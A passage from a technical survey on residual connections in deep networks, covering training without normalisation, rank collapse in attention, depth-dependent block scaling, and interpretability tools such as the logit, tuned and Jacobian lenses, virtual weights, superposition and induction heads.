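Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) had already trained residual networks without normalisation in *Fixup Initialization*. They initialised the last layer of every block to zero, so that each block starts by copying its input exactly, and scaled down the block's other weights by an amount that depends on depth. They also added a few learnable multipliers and offsets. With Fixup, a 10,000-layer network learned as fast as one with batch normalisation, though they could run only one pass through the training data at that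 depth.

Full training runs showed that Fixup solves the optimisation problem but can leave networks more prone to overfitting. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet with Fixup had a lower training error than the version with batch normalisation but a higher test error, 27.6% against 23.6%. Adding mixup, which trains on blends of two images to reduce overfitting, lowered the test error to 24.0% with Fixup and 23.3% with batch normalisation. In machine translation, where the standard recipe already included strong regularisation, transformers with Fixup matched or slightly beat those with layer normalisation. SkipInit also matched batch normalisation on ImageNet with mini-batches of 256 images, but fell four percentage points behind with 4,096. De and Smith concluded that normalisation separately helps by allowing larger learning rates, which matter when batches are large.

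### Rank collapse in transformers

Attention creates a problem that convolutional networks do not have. Each attention head averages vectors from several tokens, which makes the resulting vectors more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, showed that in a stack of attention layers without residual connections or MLPs, all the token vectors quickly become the same, so they no longer distinguish one position from another. They called this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

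Their bound limits the spread of the token vectors, meaning the vectors' distance from the nearest arrangement in which all are equal. After one layer, the spread is at most a constant times the cube of its previous value, and the constant grows with the size of the weights and the number of heads. Once the spread is small enough, the number of zeros after its decimal point roughly triples at each layer. Simple averaging with fixed weights would shrink the spread by only a constant factor per layer. Attention shrinks it faster because its weights depend on the tokens, and as the tokens become alike, every position computes nearly the same average.

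Two tokens are enough to see the cube appear. Let each be a single number, x and −x, and let the attention score between two tokens be their product. Token x then gives itself a score of x² and the other token −x². The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weighted average works out to x · tanh(x²), which is close to x³ when x is small. The other token's average is the same number with a minus sign. Starting from 1 and −1, the gap between the tokens changes as follows:

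| Attention layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the tokens | 2 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.0005 | 0.00000000003 |

With a residual connection, the first token becomes x + x · tanh(x²), and the gap grows from 2 to 3.52 in the first layer instead of shrinking.

The bound guarantees collapse only for small weights and small initial spread, but Dong and colleagues observed it well outside that range. When they removed the residual connections from three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, the token vectors converged rapidly, whether or not the models had been trained. Keeping the MLPs did not prevent this, although in theory they can slow it. The trained MLPs may have failed because their inputs were unlike those they were trained on. The proof that residual connections help shows only that some settings of the weights preserve the spread. It does not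 establish how much of the spread survives in a typical model.

Dong and colleagues also tested paths directly in six-layer attention networks trained on small tasks such as sorting letters. Paths through a single attention head were enough to get over 80% accuracy on a memorisation task and over 60% on sorting. Longer paths by themselves did little better than guessing. These results support the short-path account with evidence from the paths' outputs, whereas Veit and colleagues had measured the gradient on each path.

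### Training plain networks with other repairs

If residual connections help only by giving the network a good starting point, reaching that starting point another way should make them unnecessary. Martens and colleagues recount that by 2018, Xiao and others had trained plain convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10 by starting from carefully scaled orthogonal filters. However, these networks trained much more slowly than residual ones.

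Martens and colleagues tried to close the gap in speed. They tracked how the cosine similarity of two inputs changes as the inputs pass through a network with random weights. In a deep plain network, almost every pair of inputs ends up with the same similarity, so the output no longer shows which inputs were alike. For one popular activation function, the slope of the similarity curve for nearly identical inputs is 1.07 per layer, which compounds to about 1,000 over 100 layers and about a billion over 300.

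Their method, deep kernel shaping, scales and shifts the input and output of each activation function to keep this compounded effect within a chosen limit for the network's depth. The layers can still represent the same functions. On ImageNet, plain networks with deep kernel shaping trained about as fast as standard ResNets but were slightly less accurate on new images. This speed required both the shaping and K-FAC, a stronger optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss surface's curvature to choose its steps. With ordinary gradient descent, networks with the shaping matched ResNet's speed only if they kept their residual connections.

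Deep kernel shaping doesn't apply to attention, where the similarity of two tokens after a layer depends on all the other tokens. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) found that a standard 36-block transformer without residual connections barely learned, with its training loss stuck at about 7.5 even with layer normalisation. They then initialised the attention layers so that the effects of successive layers largely cancel. Tokens start with a chosen pattern of similarity that decreases with the distance between them, and this pattern changes only slowly with depth. The queries, which help set the attention weights, start at zero, so fixed offsets produce the pattern until training changes the queries.

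With this repair, the 36-block transformer reached a training loss of around 2.8 to 3.0 without residual connections or normalisation. On a larger dataset, a 32-block version needed about five times as many training steps to match a standard transformer. Extra depth also helped only after long training. A 72-block network had a higher loss than a 36-block one after 100,000 steps (3.25 against 3.12), but a lower loss after a million (2.11 against 2.20). When Bobby He and colleagues restored weighted residual connections, still without normalisation, the transformer no longer needed the extra training steps.

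More recently, Ji and colleagues found that vision transformers fail to train without the residual connections around attention but perform only slightly worse without those around the MLPs, according to the summary in *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025). This is consistent with rank collapse, since only attention averages tokens together. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) shows that an MLP without a skip connection generally cannot match one that has it using the same number of hidden units. It can if it has as many extra hidden units as the stream has dimensions, using the identity behind the "looks linear" initialisation. These results concern which functions the MLP can represent and don't establish whether training would find them.

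*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that transformers without residual connections train effectively with orthogonal initialisation, a spectral or second-order optimiser (such as K-FAC), and a depth-dependent adjustment to how sharply attention focuses. In residual transformers, training produces a few extreme activation values, which make the activations hard to store at low precision. The residual-free models largely avoid these values and so degrade less when compressed, but the study describes a trade-off between this benefit and accuracy.

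Even fairly shallow transformers train worse when residual connections are removed without such repairs. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) reports lower training error with the connections in models of 2, 6 and 10 layers. But these models began as the first layers of a pretrained transformer, whose weights had adapted to residual connections, so the comparison favours keeping them.

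### Scaling block outputs with depth

The same variance argument shows how large a block's output should be. Multiply each of n blocks by a factor n^(−α). If the outputs have a variance of about 1 and random, unrelated directions, their variances add up to

n · n^(−2α) = n^(1−2α).

This stays bounded as n grows only if α is at least ½, and α = ½ gives a scaling factor of 1/√n. In a network without normalisation, each block scaled this way multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/n instead of doubling it, so over n blocks the variance grows by a factor of less than e (about 2.72).

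The assumption that blocks' outputs point in unrelated directions holds for random weights but not during training. Zhang and colleagues showed that a gradient step changes the outputs of different blocks in highly correlated ways, because the blocks are all updated to reduce the same error. These correlated changes add up in proportion to n rather than √n, so each block should change the network's output by only about 1/n per step.

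The two ways to meet this condition are to scale each block by 1/√n or by 1/n. The first lets the weights change by only about 1/√n, while the second lets them change by a fixed amount at any depth. The difference matters when a block has two weight matrices, A and B, as an MLP does. If training changes them by a and b, their product changes by aB + Ab + ab. With 1/√n scaling, ab shrinks relative to the other terms as depth grows, so each block learns almost as if it were linear in its weights. With 1/n scaling, all three terms keep their relative size.

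*Don't be lazy* (2025), by Dey and colleagues, calls the 1/n rule CompleteP. The rule is meant to let engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a large one. In pre-norm transformers of 2 to 128 layers, the best settings carried over with the 1/n factor but not with 1/√n or no factor, and training was also more efficient with 1/n. *MuCon* (2026) explains that engineers apply the rule relative to a base model, so in a network four times as deep as the base, each block's output is multiplied by ¼.

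Later tests mostly support the rule. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) extends it to newer optimisers and finds that it works from 3 to 192 layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives 1/√n for blocks with one weight matrix and 1/n for blocks with more, and its experiments on GPT-2-style models favour 1/n. But *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports that with its optimiser, which directly controls the size of each update, the best learning rate stayed the same under all three scaling schemes tried. Whether a particular factor is needed may therefore depend partly on the optimiser.

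### Necessary or convenient

Deep networks can be trained without residual connections. The optimisation account predicted this, and networks successfully modified to train without them confirm it. Without these connections, convolutional networks need a stronger optimiser and lose a little accuracy, while transformers trained with a standard optimiser needed about five times as much training. The connections around attention are the hardest to replace.

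Residual connections are not sufficient either, because a deep residual network whose blocks start at full strength fails to train. In the designs that succeed, signals keep their size at initialisation and different inputs or tokens stay distinguishable, even in a deep network. A residual connection with small block outputs is worth using because it achieves this with one addition and works with ordinary optimisers.

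The explanations overlap too much to establish any one of them as the cause of degradation. For instance, scaling down the blocks keeps gradients correlated and also brings the network closer to the identity, so its success supports both accounts. The explanations also mostly describe networks with random weights. After training, a network that started near the identity may have blocks that refine an estimate or blocks that exchange specific information. *Muon as a Residual Connection* emphasises a role that continues after initialisation, in which the connection passes both a block's input and its output to later layers. Finding out how those layers use them requires examining trained models.

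## Reading predictions from intermediate layers, 2020 to 2026

The refinement account began with image classifiers, but language models offer a more direct way to check it. Researchers can decode the stream partway through the model and see whether its guess at the next word improves with depth. (A layer here means an attention sublayer together with the MLP sublayer that follows it.)

### The logit lens

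The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. Let xₘ be the stream vector after layer m, let U be the unembedding, and let each F be what a later layer adds. The full model computes the logits

U · LN(xₘ + Fₘ₊₁ + … + Fₙ).

The logit lens leaves out everything that the later layers would add:

logit lens(xₘ) = U · LN(xₘ).

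The lens isn't guaranteed to give a meaningful result, because a network could compute the same function as GPT-2 while rotating its vector at every layer, and the lens would then return noise until the end. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. The first is the residual connection, which makes it easy for a layer to leave the vector as it is, so directions tend to keep their meaning unless there is a reason to change. The second is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Ten changes of 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the penalty, whereas a single change of 1 adds 1.

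The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, its earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses. After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and finally a comma, though the correct answer was "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction usually already ranked high among the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

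GPT-2's copying of a rare word looks more like storage than refinement. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word that the unembedding did not reveal at the position where the model made the prediction. At the first "plasma", the lens still ranked that word unusually high in later layers, which suggests that the model preserved it there for later positions to copy. As nostalgebraist cautioned, the lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

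### Where the logit lens fails

How well the method worked depended heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and that keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens helped only somewhat. Belrose and colleagues reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the method gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token, whereas GPT-2's intermediate layers had almost never resembled the input.

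Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased. On average over a large body of text, it gives some words much more probability than the final layer does, and others much less. They measured this bias with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match, and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

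Bias matters for the refinement account because Greff and colleagues required, for ResNets, that a block's errors average to zero. If one can predict which words will gain probability in later layers, the intermediate readout is not a best guess from the information available so far. Either the model does not hold a running estimate in this sense, or the lens decodes it wrongly.

### The tuned lens and representational drift

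The tuned lens corrects the vector before decoding it:

tuned lens(xₘ) = U · LN(Aₘxₘ + bₘ).

The matrix Aₘ and the vector bₘ are learned separately for each layer, while the model stays frozen. The vector bₘ corrects for the logit lens's assumption that the remaining layers add nothing. If those layers add roughly the same thing to every text, the model can come to rely on that addition, and bₘ supplies its average.

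The matrix A corrects for representational drift, a change with depth in how the stream represents information. To measure drift, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance of the stream vectors at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much the entries vary and which ones vary together. Two outlier dimensions that appeared at layer 4 dominated the result. After the researchers removed them, the similarity between two layers' covariances fell steadily with the distance between the layers. A correction learned at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss tended to be larger where the covariances were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78).

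Drift is evidence against the idea that the residual stream has one fixed coordinate system. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it, but a later layer can move information to a different direction by adding it there and subtracting the original. The same direction can therefore mean different things at different depths. Residual connections make a fixed coordinate system easy to keep, but training may not produce one. The covariances alone don't prove that layers move information this way, since they would also change if later layers only added new information.

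Training chooses A and b to minimise the average KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts the model hasn't learned. Each lens trains for 250 steps, and a full set takes under an hour on eight graphics processors.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its predictions generally improved from layer to layer, and its bias was far smaller. These results are partly due to training, which optimizes the lens to match the final output. The low bias shows that the lens can extract a nearly unbiased estimate from the stream, but not that the stream contains one in a form the model uses.

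Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on eleven tasks and recorded, for each example, the layer after which the model's top prediction stopped changing. On every task, this layer tended to be later for examples that the model had taken longer to learn during training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. Harder examples thus seem to need more layers, which gives the refinement account more support.

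Later layers can make a prediction less accurate even as they bring it closer to the model's final output. Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt contains examples with wrong answers, predictions from intermediate layers can be more accurate than the final one. Belrose and colleagues found the same in BLOOM and GPT-Neo using the tuned lens.

### Does the model use the same features?

A learned lens might rely on information in the stream that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the stream vector's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. They then removed the same directions from the running model and measured the change in its final output.

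At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects of directions on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. However, even the directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the model, so the model also uses information that the lens does not capture.

A second test replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text and measured whether the lens's and the model's predictions changed in the same way. In Pythia 160M, agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. It was also better in later layers, so the causal evidence is weakest in the earlier layers, where the correction makes the most difference.

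### Single updates that promote words

The same projection works on what a layer adds. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each hidden unit:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ.

Only the activations a depend on the input. If we ignore the final normalisation, multiplying vᵢ by U gives each hidden unit a fixed list of word scores, Uvᵢ, which its activation scales. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) developed this view in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated each MLP output as an update to a distribution over words and found that the individual vectors often promote words with a recognisable theme. Belrose and colleagues give prepositions and countries as examples of the word clusters that appear in such projections.

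Researchers have also used these vectors to change a model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues tried to reduce toxic language by editing them. Choosing the vectors with the tuned lens worked better than with the logit lens in OPT-125M, but the two lenses worked equally well in other models.

In these findings, refinement means that MLPs raise the scores of candidate words a little at a time. But the projection shows only a vector's direct effect on the output. If a vector mainly affects the output through a later layer that reads it, using what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, its list of words may be misleading.

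### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took account of those indirect effects. Working at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, they calculated how a small change to an intermediate vector would alter what the model goes on to say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses the matrix

Jₘ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂xₘ(t).

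Each entry of a Jacobian is the rate at which one entry of the final vector changes with one entry of the intermediate vector. The average covers many texts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onward, so it includes effects on words the model has yet to reach. The readout is

Jacobian lens(xₘ) = U · LN(Jₘxₘ).

The formula is closely related to the gradient formula in "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks". When t′ = t, the Jacobian equals I + ∂S/∂xₘ, where S is the sum of everything the later layers add. The logit lens keeps only the I, which is the path that skips all the remaining blocks. The Jacobian lens adds a linear approximation of every other path. When t′ is a later position, the Jacobian has no I term, because only attention moves information between positions.

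Averaging is meant to separate what a vector generally makes the model likely to output from its effect in one text. Suppose the stream has two entries, the unembedding uses only the first to score "spider", and an early layer stores "spider" in the second, giving (0, 3). A later layer copies the second entry into the first only when the word suits the text, which happens one time in ten. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The slope from the second entry to the first is 1 when the layer copies and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.1. The Jacobian lens therefore gives "spider" a score of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 (ignoring normalisation), even in a text where the model will never output the word.

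The lens also assigns each token a direction in the stream, given by the token's row in the matrix U · Jₘ. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a step in this direction raises the token's score more, on average over contexts, than an equal step in any other direction. This result holds to first order and assumes that the linear part of the final normalisation is folded into U.

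Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Even with ten sequences, their lens was better than the other two at finding known intermediate concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From noise to concepts to the next word

Gurnee and colleagues numbered Sonnet 4.5's layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of full depth, and found that the readouts fell into three ranges. In roughly the first third, the readouts were mostly noise, with scores that hardly favoured any word. From about layer 38 to layer 92, recognisable concepts appeared and often stayed at the top for several positions in a row. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token.

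In one test they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in a range of middle layers was "orange", which was neither the current input nor the next token. In the final layers, "edly", the rest of the word, replaced it. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate result 21 ranked first around layer 71, 42 about eight points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

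The three lenses gave different accounts of a question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken middle step was "Mars":

| Lens | Vector it decodes | How the correction is found | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | x | no correction | fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | Ax + b | training to match the final output | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| Jacobian | Jx | averaging derivatives | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

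All three readouts came from the same stream vectors. From the tuned lens alone, we might conclude that the model predicted "red" early and grew more confident. The Jacobian lens suggests that the model first identified the planet in question. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early clues about what kind of word is coming to predict the most likely word of that kind. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's learned matrix was almost the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. A smooth sequence of tuned-lens predictions is therefore poor evidence that the model is refining a prediction in those layers.

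At most layers, the Jacobian lens predicts the next token less accurately than the other two methods. This is expected because it looks for anything the model might output later, rather than tracking the model's current prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether later layers use the stored words by swapping a vector's components along two of the lens's directions and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The model answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the components for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to "6", though neither word appeared in the prompt. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer that matched the new middle step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

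Exchanging middle steps took effect at layers about 17 points earlier than exchanging answers did. The model therefore held the middle step before it had computed the answer, and the "spider" direction did not work only because it contained a little of the answer "8". Later layers worked from the stored middle step, which fits the shared-channel account. The result fits the refinement account only if "spider" counts as a rough version of "8".

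An experiment that does not depend on the lens also provides evidence for where the middle range starts. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in different proportions and gave the model the blends. In the early layers, the stream vector changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The researchers still don't know whether the lens's noisy output before that layer means that the early layers hold no such concepts or that an average derivative, taken over so many later layers, fails to detect them.

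### What happens without these directions

At any one position, only about 25 of the lens's directions are active at above-chance levels, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the stream. To test how much the model relies on them, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector's components along the ten most active directions at every position, over a band of layers. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would not simply delete the answer.

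With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage, but it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation and sonnets. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, perhaps because the written steps held some of what would otherwise have to stay in the stream.

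Performance on trivia questions also fell, although they may need only one step of recall, so the losses do not depend simply on how hard a task is. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on these directions.

Suppression also shows why a model may not be using a word that appears in the lens. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to identify the passage's language, and changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

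Conversely, an empty readout doesn't mean that the information is missing. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer.

### Directions with many connections

The lens's directions are also unusually well connected to the model's weights. When Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP, the lens's directions in the middle layers produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions along which individual MLP units write produced outputs about the same size as random ones. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), puts the difference in the number of connections at about a hundredfold in some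 parts of the network.

Certain attention heads carry these directions from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that did this most faithfully. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's next-token choice changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so the heads mainly affected information the stream held for later use.

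Some of this connectivity follows from how the lens works. Its directions come from derivatives taken backward through the later layers, so they line up with those layers' input weights. The connections to earlier layers are better evidence, because the Jacobian does not involve those layers' weights. The output weights of MLP units in the earlier layers were also more strongly connected to features aligned with the lens than to other features, especially towards the end of the middle range.

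### Open models and objections

Other researchers can test the method on models with public weights. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on one such model for a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *JLence*, a reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, checks its Jacobians against direct measurements of small changes and finds agreement to within 1 or 2%. This confirms the calculation but not the interpretation of the results.

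*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares two of the lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is the same order as in the Claude models, but the result comes from a single prompt.

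In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that, in theory, the lens favours "coherent features", which behave like the directions in which a small disturbance grows fastest through the layers. In open models, the lens identified these features better than standard methods did. They argue that this bias explains the earlier results, but take no position on whether the features form a workspace. If they are right, the lens finds the content that later layers amplify most and may miss other information stored in the stream.

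In the newsletter article *anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel argues that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure and that Anthropic drew the boundaries between the ranges of layers after the fact. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* is more favourable but also warns against reading too much into post-hoc analysis. Gurnee and colleagues concede both of Hoel's points in part. On two-step questions, the Jacobian lens found only modestly more of the middle steps than the logit lens, although its advantage was large on some other tasks, such as arithmetic. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions when the model answered two-step questions also changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's directions.

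The later boundary is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues placed it where the readouts began to match the output, but they note that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle range too. A model can therefore refine its next word in the same layers where it stores concepts for later, and a readout alone may not show which purpose a word serves. Experiments that skip late layers measure more directly how much refinement remains.

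## The residual stream as a shared channel, 2021

The logit lens and its successors decode the residual stream at a chosen depth. Elhage and colleagues argued that the stream is only the sum of what many components have added, so it isn't the basic object to study. They instead multiplied out the weights to find how each component connects to the others and to the logits. They did this for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and left biases and layer normalisation out of the equations.

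### Reading and writing

Each component reads from the residual stream through its input matrix and writes to it by adding a result through its output matrix. The stream only carries the sum. Elhage and colleagues trace models built around such a stream to highway networks and LSTMs.

Attention heads do not seem to fit this description at first. In the usual formulation, a sublayer stacks the result vectors r₁, r₂, … of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. But that matrix can be cut into blocks, one for each head, and then

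[O₁ O₂ …] · (r₁, r₂, …) = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + …

Each head therefore makes its own independent addition to the stream. At position i, one head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the stream vector at position j, V is the matrix that reads from it, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The weights A determine where the information comes from. The product OV determines what the head takes from that position and in which direction it writes it. Two more matrices, Q and K, produce the attention weights: the score between two positions is the dot product of a query, Qxᵢ, and a key, Kxⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.

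### Virtual weights in three dimensions

Suppose an early component has internal activations a and adds Oa to the stream. A later component with input matrix R then receives

R(x + Oa + other additions) = Rx + (RO)a + R(other additions).

The product RO is the two components' virtual weights, and it doesn't involve the layers in between.

In a stream with three entries, an early component might mark French text by writing along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), while a later component reads along (1, 0, 0). The strength of their connection is the dot product of the two directions, 0.6. If the early component writes with strength 5, the stream gains (3, 4, 0) and the later component receives 3. Another component that reads along (0, 0, 1) receives nothing. A layer in between could add (0, 2, 0) without affecting either reader.

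A quarter turn of the whole space about the third axis sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). The writing direction becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 0), the first reading direction becomes (0, 1, 0), and their dot product is still 0.6. Rotating the embedding, the unembedding and every component's matrices in this way changes the numbers in the stream but not the model's output. Single entries of the stream vector therefore have no special meaning, so the framework uses directions and subspaces instead.

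The same argument fails for a ResNet, because ReLU treats each entry separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The original ResNet applies ReLU to the sum, and the pre-activation version applies it between the sum and each block's first weights, so in both, the product of two weight matrices does not give the connection between two blocks. Elhage and colleagues point out this difference, so the shared-channel reading does not apply to ResNets unchanged.

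Layer normalisation also comes between a transformer's residual stream and the components that read from it, but it interferes less. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift are fixed operations that can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step, dividing by the vector's standard deviation, scales everything a component reads by the same number.

### More features than dimensions

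In three dimensions, three features can each have their own axis, but a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. In the most even arrangement, the four features point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, along (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3 to give it length 1. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −⅓.

If one feature is present with strength 3, its reader receives 3 and the other three readers receive −1. If two features are present, each with strength 3, their readers receive 2 and the others −2. If all four are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and every reader receives 0. The arrangement works only when few features are present at once. Storing features in this way, with more features than dimensions, is called superposition.

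Elhage and colleagues compared the stream's dimensions to bandwidth, and expected them to be in high demand in real models. An MLP usually has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the hidden units in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, as do those in later layers that might need their output. An attention head, by contrast, typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions, in a stream that may have thousands, so two heads can use separate subspaces and not interact. In large models, the embedding and unembedding also use a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free.

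Overlap makes virtual weights harder to interpret, since a large one may serve no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation and expressed it as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse. Training would not make the weight large if the model could learn each connection separately, but the connections among 4,096 tokens had to share a stream with 256 dimensions.

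Nicholas Turner and colleagues then ranked all the virtual weights by how much each affected the output on real text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the final training loss was about 3.33). Ranking by raw size worked far worse, so although virtual weights describe connections that exist in the model, their size is a poor guide to which ones it depends on.

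### Components that erase

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components free up space in the residual stream by reading a direction and writing its negative. Some MLP units had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attended mainly to their own position with an OV matrix that reversed much of what it read. These components might clear space routinely or delete information only in certain contexts.

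Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing most of an earlier head's output in a four-layer model with MLPs. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the stream, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The value stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 90% of the output.

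To check that these six heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the earlier head's output from what the six read through their V matrices, but otherwise left it in the stream. The value then stayed at 0.91. This is good evidence of one component cancelling another through the stream, but only for one head in one small model.

### One layer as a sum of paths

A transformer with no layers can only multiply the current token's embedding by the unembedding U, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Adding one attention sublayer gives, for the logits at position i,

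logits = U eᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · U OₕVₕ eⱼ,

where e is a token's embedding and h runs over the heads. Every term is a path from an input token to the output. The direct term still deals only in pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama". The head terms let an earlier token affect the prediction.

Each head term involves three tokens: the earlier one that the head attends to, the current one, and the one whose logit changes. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". In the 12-head model that Elhage and colleagues examined, ten heads appeared to mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit.

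The formula also explains a type of mistake. The earlier and current tokens together determine where a head attends, but the earlier token alone determines what it promotes. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. Although the formula is exact, the model is still hard to understand because one head's table of effects between tokens has about 2.5 billion entries.

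### Two layers and induction heads

With two attention layers, a later head can read what an earlier head wrote. If it does so through V, the two heads act as a single combined head, which moves information in two hops. If it does so through Q or K, the earlier head changes where the later one attends. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer model relied mainly on composition through K, through which it formed what they called induction heads.

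An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Nathan", split into the tokens "N" and "athan", and later reaches another "N". The simplest version of the mechanism has three steps:

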